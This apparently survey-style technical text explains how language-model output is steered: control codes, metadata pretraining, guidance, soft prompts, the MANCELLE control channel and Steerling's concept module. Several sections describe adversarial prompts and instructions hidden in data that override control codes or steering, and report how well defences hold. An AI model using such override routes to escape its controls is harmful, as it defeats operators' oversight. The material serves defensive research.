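The output doesn't have to contain the tag. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule discards the first two, however fluent they are. The rule is relative, so it would still keep two candidates if all four probabilities were above 0.50.

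The main measure was the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is harmless material but can still weaken safety training. With standard pretraining, this share was 38.8 percent. Training only on the safest text raised it to 43.8 percent, possibly because the model had no unsafe text to learn caution from. Adding unsafe text that another model had rewritten with context lowered it to 33.6 percent. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and moral lessons to 20.0 percent. The full recipe, which included the tag, lowered it to 8.4 percent.

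Maini and colleagues also tested when to add the tag. The success rate was about 8 percent with tagging during pretraining, and about 30 percent with standard pretraining and tags added only during instruction tuning. They conclude that the tag has to come early. That may well be true, but 8 percent is also the figure for the full recipe, so some of the difference seems to come from the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The drop from 20.0 to 8.4 percent is a better guide to what the tag and its decoding method contributed.

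### When labels help a model learn

Labels might also make training more efficient, since a model can predict text more easily when a label identifies it as coming from, say, an encyclopedia. This would give developers a reason to label their data even if controlling the model's output wasn't their goal. By 2025 there was some evidence for this efficiency gain. One group reported that its method, MeCo, made pretraining 33 percent faster by putting web addresses before documents.

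Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a cost. They trained small transformers on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five binary labels identified the grammar behind each string. Half of the training strings came with some or all of their labels, and the other half came with none. The researchers then gave each model the start of a string without any labels and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically:

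| Length of the opening | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 83% |

The models trained on three or five labels failed almost completely with short openings and caught up with longer ones. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. If a model gets an opening *x* without its labels *j*, its prediction for the continuation *y* is an average over all the labels that could apply:

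p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x), summed over all possible *j*

Labels in the training data make the first factor, p(y | x, j), easier to learn, but they also give the model less training on the second, inferring the labels from the text. This is easy with 25 tokens but hard with five, and probes confirmed that after five tokens the hidden states of these models contained little information about the labels. A developer who trains with "formal" and "informal" codes and then leaves them out may have a similar problem with short prompts.

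Results on real text are more favourable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and left the label empty for 10 percent of the data. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of standard training on all 100 billion. This was with five worked examples in the benchmark prompts; without them there was little gain, which fits Higuchi's account. Quality ratings and labels for topic and format did not speed up training. The researchers also could not reproduce the MeCo result, possibly because their data and evaluation were different.

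Later that year, in *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) attributed the failure of the other labels to their coarseness. The quality ratings had only three levels. Ratings at least ten times finer sped up training as much as web addresses did. Open-ended topic descriptions from a language model also helped, saving 20 billion tokens. Using addresses and fine ratings together brought no lasting benefit.

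Developers of large models have also adopted the practice of labelling training text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes adding readable labels for content type, language, domain and source to the pretraining text. The stated purpose is efficient learning, but a model trained this way also learns p(x | c) for those labels.

### Turning a code up

Supplying a code only gives the probabilities the model learned for text with that label. To strengthen the effect, a developer can run the model twice at each step, with the code and without it, and exaggerate the difference. Each token *x* then gets the score:

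score(x) = log p(x) + g × [log p(x | c) − log p(x)]

Both probabilities also depend on the text so far, which the formula omits. The number *g* sets the strength of the code's effect. At *g* = 0 the code has no effect, at *g* = 1 the result is ordinary conditional generation, and above 1 the effect is stronger than anything in the training data. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The technique comes from image generation, where it is called classifier-free guidance.

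Suppose the model has read "I would like to" and can continue with "purchase" or "buy". Without a code their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and with the code "formal" they are 0.6 and 0.4. For *g* = 2, using natural logarithms:

- purchase: −0.916 + 2 × (−0.511 + 0.916) = −0.105
- buy: −0.511 + 2 × (−0.916 + 0.511) = −1.322

Softmax gives "purchase" a probability of 0.900 ÷ (0.900 + 0.267), or about 0.77. At *g* = 3 it would be 0.88. Each increase of 1 in *g* multiplies the odds on "purchase" by 2.25, much as each addition of a formality direction multiplied them by a fixed factor in the earlier toy example. Unlike a direction, which stays the same, guidance recalculates the difference at every step from the text so far.

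Guidance can also be too strong, as the added direction was with "pursuant". Suppose the code raises that word's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, a factor of 20. At *g* = 3, the formula multiplies 0.001 by 20 three times, which gives 8, compared with about 1.3 for "purchase" and 0.2 for "buy". After softmax, "pursuant" has a probability of more than 80 percent.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested guidance on their models with 50 prompts on health and 50 on history, and had GPT-4o rate the continuations from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. With matching topic and format labels and *g* = 1.5, the average rating rose from 8.01 to 9.07 on health and from 5.35 to 7.15 on history. Topic labels, which had not sped up training, gave the largest improvements.

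A model trained without labels generally gained less from the same treatment. With the label "Quality Score: 5" and history as the topic, however, it did better than the model trained on quality labels, 7.04 against 6.45. An ordinary model can interpret "Quality Score: 5" as plain English, so some of the effect of a readable code may not come from conditional training.

The researchers also gave a model the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with labels for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. At *g* = 1, the model generated text in which the assassins feared his power, followed by a passage on Roman clothing. At *g* = 2 the stated reason was his taste in makeup, and at *g* = 4 it was too much jewelry. The researchers present this as a demonstration of strong steering. It does demonstrate that, but the label was meant to set the topic and also changed the stated reason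 for the assassination.

### Learning only the vector

Conditional training requires labels for a large body of text and updates the whole model. A cheaper method starts from a finished model, keeps all its weights fixed, and learns a single new embedding *v* from a set of examples. The developer collects, say, a hundred formal letters and looks for the vector that makes them most probable:

choose *v* to maximise the sum of log p(x | v) over the examples *x*

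She puts *v* where the first token's embedding would go, calculates how changes to its entries would affect the probability of the letters, adjusts it, and repeats. People call the result a soft prompt, because it takes the place of a prompt but doesn't have to match any word in the vocabulary. A soft prompt usually consists of several such vectors. A variant called prefix-tuning also supplies learned vectors to the attention modules in every layer, so it influences the later computation more directly.

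Textual inversion applies the idea to image generators that work from captions. A user starts with a few photographs of something no existing word describes, such as a particular clay figure. The procedure adds a new word for the figure, pairs the photographs with captions such as "a photo of" followed by that word, and adjusts only the word's embedding until the generator can reconstruct the photographs from their captions. The user can then put the word in other captions, for example to generate an image of the figure on a beach. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught a language model a new word for response length in a similar way.

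These methods fall between a labelled attribute and an implicit concept. A person defines the attribute by choosing examples, but the model was trained without that label. The methods add only one or more learned vectors to the model. In a model like Fan's, with 1.5 billion parameters and hidden states of 2,048 entries, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has about 41,000 numbers. Success with so few adjustable numbers suggests that the model could already write formally and that the prompt mainly brings out this ability. It doesn't show that the model has a single internal variable for formality, since the prompt might trigger several things at once.

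The human half of the concept is also weaker for a soft prompt than for a label, which has a name that someone can check against the texts. A soft prompt is defined only by its examples, and training keeps anything about them that helps with prediction. If every photograph shows the clay figure on the same wooden table, the new word may stand for both the figure and the table.

*Beyond URLs* describes an experiment that used no labels. The researchers put five new tokens before every document during pretraining and let training determine their embeddings. This recovered part of the speed-up that real labels had given. The model's attention to the tokens varied with the quality of the document, even though it had been given no quality labels. The tokens therefore carried some information about a recognisable concept, but the developer could not use them to request text of a particular quality.

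### The limits of a code

A developer has to choose the attributes before training. If she labelled her data for formality and later wants to control humour, she has no code for it. Castillo and colleagues call this pre-committing, and point out that adding new codes to pretraining means restarting it. Concept bottlenecks, which pass a model's predictions through labelled variables, also depend on a list that someone chose. CTRL's web addresses are less restrictive, since users can combine familiar parts into new addresses, but users still can't ask for anything that addresses don't indicate. Developers can also add codes by fine-tuning, but when Korbak and colleagues introduced their two tokens to models that had already trained without them, both the scores and general ability got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens.

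Even with the right list, a code stands for whatever distinguishes the texts that carry it. In the personal-information task, the detector flagged the names of people, places and organisations as well as phone numbers and email addresses, and one detection was enough for a "bad" token. A sentence about the weather in Paris would therefore count as bad. A model that follows "good" perfectly has learned to avoid names, which protects privacy but would make it hard for the model to write about history. This problem can't be seen in the scores, because they come from the same detector. Codes for a text's source are broader still. A developer who uses "Legal" to get a precise tone will also get the worries of people who post on a forum for legal advice.

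The text after a code can also outweigh it. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would make theirs misbehave. Over ten rounds, conditional training held up far better than standard training on average, but its scores kept getting worse with no sign of levelling off. The single most damaging prompts that the search found for each model had these average scores, where higher is worse:

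| Task | Standard training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On toxicity the code still helped a lot. On the other two tasks, the worst prompt did more damage to the model with the code. The Python figures should be read with some caution because the score included violations in the prompt. For personal information, the score covered only the response. The prompt there was a list of five similar email addresses, placed after the "good" token, so the model read five email addresses in a row after a token that ruled them out. In its training data, a sentence like that would have carried the "bad" token.

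Repeating the code just before the response might help, but whoever writes the prompt can always add more text after the code. Castillo and colleagues therefore move the controls into a separate channel that the text cannot alter.

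## A control channel that the text cannot write to

A control code and the text after it reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the text can contradict the code, as the list of email addresses did in Korbak's test. Castillo and colleagues argue that such failures come from using one input for both instructions and data. Their model, MANCELLE, has a separate input for controls.

### How the context sets the attribute

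Castillo and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified version of MeCo, the method from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) that puts web addresses before documents. Suppose a model's training text comes from just two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If nothing tells the model which source *f* it is continuing, its prediction for the next token is an average over both, as with the missing labels in Higuchi and colleagues' experiments:

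p(x_t | context) = Σ p(x_t | context, f) × p(f | context), summed over both sources

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source. It depends only on the context, so whoever writes the context can change it.

For example, suppose the next word is "purchase" with probability 0.8 in Wikipedia text and 0.2 in Reddit text, and the context so far makes Wikipedia 95 percent likely. The probability of "purchase" is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. Now a user adds a sentence that is 19 times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. By Bayes' rule this multiplies the odds on Reddit by 19, and a second such sentence does so again:

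| Reddit-like sentences added | Probability of Reddit | Probability of "purchase" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

A model that receives *f* as an input does not need to estimate it. With *f* set to Wikipedia, the probability of "purchase" would stay at 0.8 in all three rows.

That is slightly oversimplified, because p(x_t | context, f) also depends on the context. A Wikipedia article may quote a Reddit thread, and a good model would continue the quotation in the style of Reddit. An ordinary control code also supplies *f*, yet the text can still outweigh it. One likely reason is that codes and texts nearly always agree in the training data, so the model gets little training on which to follow when they conflict. A robust control therefore needs both protection from the text and training that makes the model rely on the control.

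A simpler way to protect instructions is to mark the data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token, turning each pair of entries (a, b) into (−b, a), and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The same word then has one vector in a developer's instruction and another in a user's document. The paper measured the effect with the separation score from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), which is high if a model obeys a stray instruction when it appears in the instructions but ignores it when it appears in the data. A model that simply joins the two inputs scores 0. Across six models, the rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions that relied on marker tokens and an explanatory prompt. It also cut the average success rate of instructions hidden in data from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark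 and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another.

The marked tokens still pass through the same layers as the instructions, and the model has to learn to treat them differently. The rotation also doesn't give developers any new concepts to control.

### From a sparse autoencoder to 844 units

MANCELLE comes in two sizes, with about 3 billion and 400 million parameters. The details here are for the larger one, MANCELLE-3B.

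Its controls come from a different model. Castillo and colleagues used a published sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, built for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. They cut their training documents into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and recorded the highest activation of every feature in each segment. They ran each segment through Gemma separately, so the features could reflect only that segment and not the rest of the document.

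More than 1,000 features were active in an average segment, and many were redundant or had no clear meaning. The researchers shortened the list in three stages:

1. They dropped features that were very rare or active in more than half of all segments, and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reject those without a consistent meaning. This left 16,261. When they inspected 150 features themselves, they agreed with about 80 percent of its judgements.
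2. They grouped features with similar descriptions, which gave 1,714 clusters.
3. They kept the 844 clusters that best covered the training text with a budget of 100 active clusters per segment.

Each of these 844 units has a plain-language description and counts as active when any of its features is active. Half the units have five features or fewer, but the largest has 176.

The training signal for a segment then lists each unit as active, lists it as inactive, or omits it. A typical signal lists about a dozen active units, those most active relative to their usual level, and a similar number of inactive ones. For a segment about a volcanic eruption, it might list geology as active and cookery as inactive, and omit travel. An omitted unit can still be present in the text, so the model learns to write without a complete description.

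A transformer called the encoder turns the listed units into vectors. A second transformer, the decoder, generates the text using these vectors through cross-attention, which lets positions in one sequence use information from another. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so if a user types "ignore the geology unit", those words go to the decoder and the encoder's vectors stay the same.

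### Making the signal worth reading

One-way attention protects the signal from the text, but the decoder could still ignore the signal. Castillo and colleagues therefore made the context less useful for prediction. They cut the training documents at 15 percent of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the text after the cuts, so an article on tax law might continue with a passage about volcanoes. At these joins, the signal also lists as inactive the units that the original continuation would have activated most strongly. The context then suggests tax law while the signal correctly indicates volcanoes and marks tax law as inactive, a conflict that ordinary labelled text rarely contains.

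The benefit of reading the signal has an exact measure, like the information that hidden states carry about a label. With C for the context, Y for the next segment and F for its signal, it is the mutual information between signal and text, given the context:

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Castillo and colleagues prove that a decoder that ignores the signal cannot have an expected loss per segment below H(Y | C), while one that uses it perfectly can reach H(Y | C, F). The difference between these two values is the mutual information, which is the most a decoder can gain from reading the channel. If it is zero, training does not favor reading the signal.

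Suppose the signal reports only whether the next segment is formal. If the context already makes a formal segment 95 percent likely, the signal can reduce the model's average prediction loss by at most 0.29 bits, which is the remaining uncertainty about formality. If the segment follows a cut and half of all segments are formal, the limit is one bit. Splicing makes the signal more useful because the context then predicts the next segment less well.

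This measures an incentive during training. It doesn't show how far a trained decoder follows the signal when the two conflict, or whether its interpretation of a unit matches the unit's description. In a comparison at 400 million parameters, splicing made steering 12.2 percent stronger at the highest setting and left fluency unchanged. It made little difference to robustness against the one attack tested. Castillo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small models' poor instruction-following. Splicing seems to help, but most of the control must come from the rest of the recipe.

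### How the model writes without a signal

In training, the signal comes from the segment the model is trying to predict, which doesn't exist yet when the model writes something new. MeCo solves a similar problem by removing the web addresses near the end of training, so that the model learns to work without them. Castillo and colleagues instead trained the decoder to predict which units will be active in the next segment, giving this second task a tenth of the weight of next-token prediction. When generating, the decoder feeds its highest predictions back to the encoder as active units and its lowest as inactive ones, about every two sentences in conversation.

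This also trains MANCELLE directly to infer attributes from context. Labels weakened that skill in the models of Higuchi and colleagues, and Castillo and colleagues did not test whether the direct training prevents this.

Text can influence the control channel indirectly, through the decoder's prediction of the next signal. It cannot change the encoder's vectors for a given signal, but it can change that prediction, and an operator steers the model by blending her own signal with it. At zero strength the model uses only its prediction, and at full strength the operator's signal replaces the prediction. The text keeps some influence at any setting in between. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect that doing so would require access to the model's internals. They ran their attacks on MANCELLE-3B at full strength, so the robustness results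 are weak evidence about intermediate settings.

### How strongly the channel steers

The main test paired each of 100 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, with ten unrelated requests. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, for addressing the request, and for fluency. The researchers got the signal for each concept by comparing the units' average activations in texts with and without the concept.

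One request was "Why is kobe beef so damn expensive?", with loans and mortgages as the concept. At full strength, MANCELLE-3B's answer attributed the price to liquidity premiums and compared the beef to "a blue-chip stock with favorable credit risk". The answer includes both the concept and the beef, but it is not a reliable source of information about either.

The closest comparison is Pythia-2.8B-SFT, an older open model of similar size that the researchers fine-tuned on most of the same conversations. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had far more training. The table gives each method at the strength that produced the most of the concept:

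| Model | Method | Concept | Request | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B | Signal from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT | Fine-tuning for each concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT | Added concept direction | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT | Prompt, after training on steered replies | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
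| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

Without steering, MANCELLE-3B scores 0.27 on the concept. The score rises only to 0.37 over the first half of the range of steering strengths, then climbs quickly to 1.31. Adding a concept direction to Pythia also gives a fairly high score, but mostly because the judge detects related words in text that is no longer coherent.

MANCELLE-3B's lead of about 0.1 over prompting Qwen could be chance, and Qwen's replies are much more fluent. Small gaps also deserve little weight. In a check of 150 replies, human raters gave the same concept score as the judge 60 percent of the time and the same fluency score 42 percent of the time. The raters agreed with one another on the concept score only 54 percent of the time.

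Pythia has the best score in the table. MANCELLE's fine-tuning data included 361,000 replies that a language model had written around randomly assigned concepts. To find out how much these replies contributed to MANCELLE's performance, Castillo and colleagues also trained Pythia on them, with the concept stated in the prompt. This raised Pythia's concept score from 0.45 to 1.61. They note that the comparison favours Pythia, which received the concept in the same form in training and in the test. Even so, strong steering evidently doesn't require a separate channel.

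### Whether the steering survives an attack

The separate channel makes more difference when someone tries to undo the steering. The researchers tested two kinds of automated attacker that added text to the request, and a third that could add optimised vectors to the input, which no ordinary user could type. These are the concept scores before and after, over 50 concepts:

| Model and method | Text from a search | Text from a trained attacker | Optimised input vectors |
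|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from examples | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B-SFT, trained on steered replies | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |

Prompting Qwen worked well until someone else added to the prompt. The trained attacker could then remove 37 of the 39 concepts that prompting had clearly steered, without ruining the replies. It did so for 2 of 37 concepts with MANCELLE-3B and 21 of 47 with the specially trained Pythia. Under the weakest attack, Pythia's replies still contained more of the concept than MANCELLE's, but under the stronger attacks MANCELLE's contained more.

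The channel mainly protects against attacks made through text. When the third attacker could also set vectors that enter MANCELLE's deeper layers, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. In another test, subtracting a concept's direction from the hidden states removed up to 39 percent of MANCELLE-3B's concept score while the replies stayed reasonably fluent, compared with 11 percent for prompted Qwen. The channel would therefore do little to stop someone who has a copy of the model and can edit its internal states.

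### The matched comparison

Pythia and MANCELLE-3B learned from different pretraining text, so the channel may not explain every difference between them. For a stricter test, Castillo and colleagues compared MANCELLE-400M with a decoder-only control of 399 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. At its highest setting, MANCELLE-400M scored 1.51 for the concept and 0.85 for fluency. Among the methods that kept the control's text readable, the best scored 0.93 for the concept and 0.98 for fluency, and it required fine-tuning for each concept. After the input attacks, MANCELLE-400M still scored 1.25 to 1.50, while no method on the control scored above 0.83.

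This is good evidence that the recipe steers strongly, but weaker evidence that the steering is robust. The control started with less steering, so it kept about as large a share of it as MANCELLE-400M did. The test also left out the strongest rival from the larger comparison. The control trained on the steered replies, but its prompts didn't include the concept that had shaped each one. A small decoder trained with that information might have closed much of the gap.

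In the matched comparison, MANCELLE-400M was also less capable than the control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25 percent, it got 20.8 percent and the control got 30.0 percent. On a programming test, it solved 1.2 percent of the problems and the control solved 10.4 percent. Castillo and colleagues attribute MANCELLE-3B's smaller deficit against Pythia to repeating its training data nearly ten times. Repetition can't fully explain the deficit at 400 million parameters, because the control used the same source documents for the same number of training steps. The smaller decoder can't fully explain it either, because a second control with the same decoder as MANCELLE-400M but no encoder got 29.0 percent on MMLU.

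### Steering from a sentence

Computing a signal from examples requires a set of texts for each concept. Castillo and colleagues also wanted operators to be able to get a signal by typing a description, such as "financial terms related to loans".

They first embedded the sentence and all 844 unit descriptions with the same sentence-embedding model and favoured the units whose descriptions were most similar to the sentence. The resulting signals had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 with those computed from examples, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. A unit's description is apparently a poor guide to what the unit does to the text. The researchers then trained a small network to correct the signal, using example-based signals for other concepts as targets. This raised the similarity to 0.41 on new concepts.

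The correction had a smaller effect on steering. It raised the concept score from 1.10 to 1.14 and fluency from 0.83 to 0.93. Signals that differ greatly from the example-based one can therefore produce replies with a similar amount of the concept. This is convenient for an operator, but makes it harder to identify the concept with any particular combination of units. Similarity to the example-based signal also poorly predicts how well a signal steers.

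Negation remains unsolved. In the experiments, descriptions of what to avoid moved the model towards the unwanted concept, so a request to stay away from mortgages could produce more text about mortgages. Describing the unwanted concept and reversing the sign of the resulting signal worked better, but the operator has to know to do this.

### Discovered in one model, labels in another

These controls fall between labelled attributes and implicit concepts. Gemma formed the underlying features without labels, and an autoencoder found them afterwards. But MANCELLE receives the same features as labels with its training text, like Korbak's "good" and "bad" tokens.

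Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, had already used features in this way. They selected the autoencoder features that most influenced each prediction of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They then trained larger models to predict those features, compress the result into a vector, and insert it among their own hidden states. A 1.38-billion-parameter model trained this way matched standard training with 21.5 percent fewer tokens, so features from a small model can be useful labels for a model ten times its size. The design was mainly meant to make learning more efficient, and it doesn't separate control from content because the model computes the inserted vectors from the text.

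Borrowing features reduces the problem of committing to attributes in advance, because nobody has to list them by hand. But the 844 units are still fixed before training starts, and a developer may later want something that no combination of them can express.

The borrowed labels can also be wrong. If a feature labeled "formal tone" actually activates on legal vocabulary, the channel will work just as reliably but protect the wrong concept. Grouping features adds to the risk, because a unit is active if any of its features is, and the signal doesn't show which one.

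### Scale and replication

All of these results come from one paper and two models, and even the larger model is small by current standards. MANCELLE-3B trained on 54 billion distinct tokens, repeated many times, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on more than 10 trillion. MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0 percent on MMLU, compared with Qwen's 57.0 percent. Nobody yet knows whether a much more capable decoder would depend on the channel as much, since it could infer more from context.

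The compute needed for labelling could also be a serious obstacle to finding out. Labelling took only 5 to 10 percent of the compute budget for MANCELLE-3B because the same labelled text was reused for many passes. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train for the same length without repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining. They have released their research code, the labelled pretraining data and the final 3B model, so other groups can at least rerun the steering and attack tests without labelling the text again.

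## Labelled concept embeddings built into the path to the output

MANCELLE's control signal reaches the text through many layers of cross-attention, so nobody can read off how much one unit contributed to a particular word. A developer could instead place labelled concepts right before the output, where each concept adds a definite amount to each logit. She could then see how much "formal tone" added to the logit for the word "purchase", and change that amount.

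### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, for classifiers. The network first estimates a set of labelled concepts and then predicts the answer from those estimates alone:

input → concepts → answer

A bird classifier might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then use them to name the species. Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the answer. Madsen and colleagues explain that in the original form, the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts, so each concept's contribution is easy to calculate. If the estimate of beak shape is wrong, a user can correct it and the answer changes accordingly.

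No list of labelled concepts covers everything that determines the next word in a text. In 2024 Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and others extended the design to generative models by adding an unlabelled channel. This channel carries whatever the labelled concepts leave out, and an extra loss discourages it from duplicating them.

The labelled channel can still carry information its labels don't describe, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. A developer who turns it up may get exactly the change in logits she calculated, along with an unintended change related to gender.

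They use this example to distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. For causal faithfulness, a variable must be part of the computation, its stated contribution must match the effect of changing it, and training must have included changes of that kind. For semantic faithfulness, the variable's description must be accurate, and the described variables together must account for a reasonable share of the prediction. The leaky "sports" variable is causally faithful but semantically unfaithful.

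### Labelling 11 billion chunks of text

Guide Labs released the base version of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept module, in February 2026. The paper by Madsen and colleagues followed in August. Training such a module requires labels on the scale of pretraining data, so the company built a labelling pipeline called Atlas:

1. The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each chunk free-form tags for such things as topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
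2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that Mistral rated as incoherent. Mistral named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged those that expressed the same idea.
3. They trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts and ran it on 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels, nearly all of them for subject matter. About 80 describe tone, the category that includes formality. Science accounts for 38 percent of the concepts because the training text contains a lot of it.

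The Atlas names seem to fit their concepts well. In a blind test that covered only 34 concepts, people looked at the words most typical of each concept and rated how well various names fitted them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses and looked incoherent in 17 percent.

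Labels are assigned to text more loosely. Mistral rated how strongly each concept was present in its chunk, with 3 meaning "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's labels, which Steerling was trained on, averaged 2.94. A fair number of chunks therefore have labels that barely apply.

### One logit, part by part

In an ordinary transformer, the last hidden state *h* goes straight to the output table. Steerling's concept module first splits it into a sum:

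*h* = known part + unknown part + leftover term

Each labelled concept has a learned embedding and, at each position, an activation between 0 and 1. The known part is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part is the same kind of sum over another 101,196 concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The leftover term is *h* minus the known and unknown parts. After the later stages of training, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones contribute at any position.

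The output table only multiplies and adds, so every logit splits into the same parts. Take the earlier toy model after "I would like to", with a hidden state of (1, 1) and the output rows (1, 1) for "purchase" and (1, −0.5) for "buy". Suppose the module finds two active known concepts:

| Part | Vector | purchase | buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Formal tone": 0.8 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| "Shopping": 0.5 × (1.2, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
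| Unknown concepts | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Leftover term | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The logit for "purchase" is 1.5 higher, and "formal tone" accounts for 1.2 of that. "Shopping" raises both words equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If a developer sets "formal tone" to zero and leaves the other rows unchanged, the logits become 1.2 and 0.9, and the probability of "purchase" falls from 0.82 to 0.57. She can calculate this without running the model again.

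### Four losses and a protection against leakage

Four losses are meant to make the three pieces of the vector meaningful. The split alone guarantees very little, because any vector can be divided into three arbitrary pieces.

The first is the language modelling loss. Steerling is a diffusion model trained to recover masked tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 positions and can fill the positions within a block in any order. The loss applies to the output after the concept module.

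The concept loss teaches the module to detect the labelled concepts. A label states only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss combines the activations *k* from the masked positions of the chunk:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × … × (1 − kₙ)

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training raises this number if the chunk has the label and lowers it otherwise. One active position is enough to make it high, so the model has to learn on its own which words express the concept. A concept that the labelling model missed counts as absent.

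The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of *h* after subtracting a known part built from the correct labels. The closer the match, the smaller the leftover term. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts to keep them from encoding the same information, but it detects only linear relationships.

The language modelling loss also encourages leakage, since it rewards any use of the activations that improves prediction. For example, an activation of 0.84 rather than 0.81 for "formal tone" could come to signal that the next word is a name. Koh and colleagues avoided this by training the concept estimates separately and giving the rest of the network the correct concepts. Madsen and colleagues use a gradual version called teacher forcing. With some probability, training replaces the predicted known part with one built from the correct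 labels, which cannot carry hidden signals.

This probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during pretraining. In a test on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, letting it fall to 0 had no effect on general ability. But the score for how well concept embeddings matched their labels levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. The researchers then lowered it to 0 in a second stage, mid-training, because the model has no correct labels when it generates text.

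Teacher forcing protects the activations more than the embeddings. Like a control code, an embedding can still pick up whatever else its labelled texts share, so the embedding for "formal tone" might also raise the probability of "invoice", not just "hereby".

### Adding and suppressing a concept

To make the text more formal, an operator takes the embedding of "formal tone", scales it to length 1, and adds it to the hidden states with a strength γ. Steerling does this at every position that is still masked, in every layer from a chosen depth onward. To combine several concepts, it sums their embeddings before scaling. The embeddings are already model parameters, so the operator doesn't have to estimate a direction after training.

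The same γ affects some concepts much more than others, because their directions align differently with the output table. Madsen and colleagues therefore set it separately for each concept. Writing *e* for the scaled embedding, *w* for a token's row in the table, and τ for a target that applies to all concepts:

γ = τ ÷ (the largest value of *e* · *w* for any token)

Suppose adding one concept's direction at strength 1 increases the logit of the token it raises most by 2, while another concept's direction increases the logit of its top token by only 0.5. To reach a target increase of 4, the strengths must be 2 and 8. But this equalises only the direct effect of a single addition. Steerling adds the direction in several layers, so the final change in the logits can be quite different from the target.

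Suppression combines two changes. One is the same addition with a negative γ. The other acts directly on the logits and lowers each token according to its alignment with the concept, *e* · *w*. Plain subtraction causes trouble here, because some tokens have a negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. In the toy model, with a suppression strength of 2 and an unrelated word added:

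| Token | Logit before | Alignment with "formal tone" | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| purchase | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| buy | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| breakpoints | −1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

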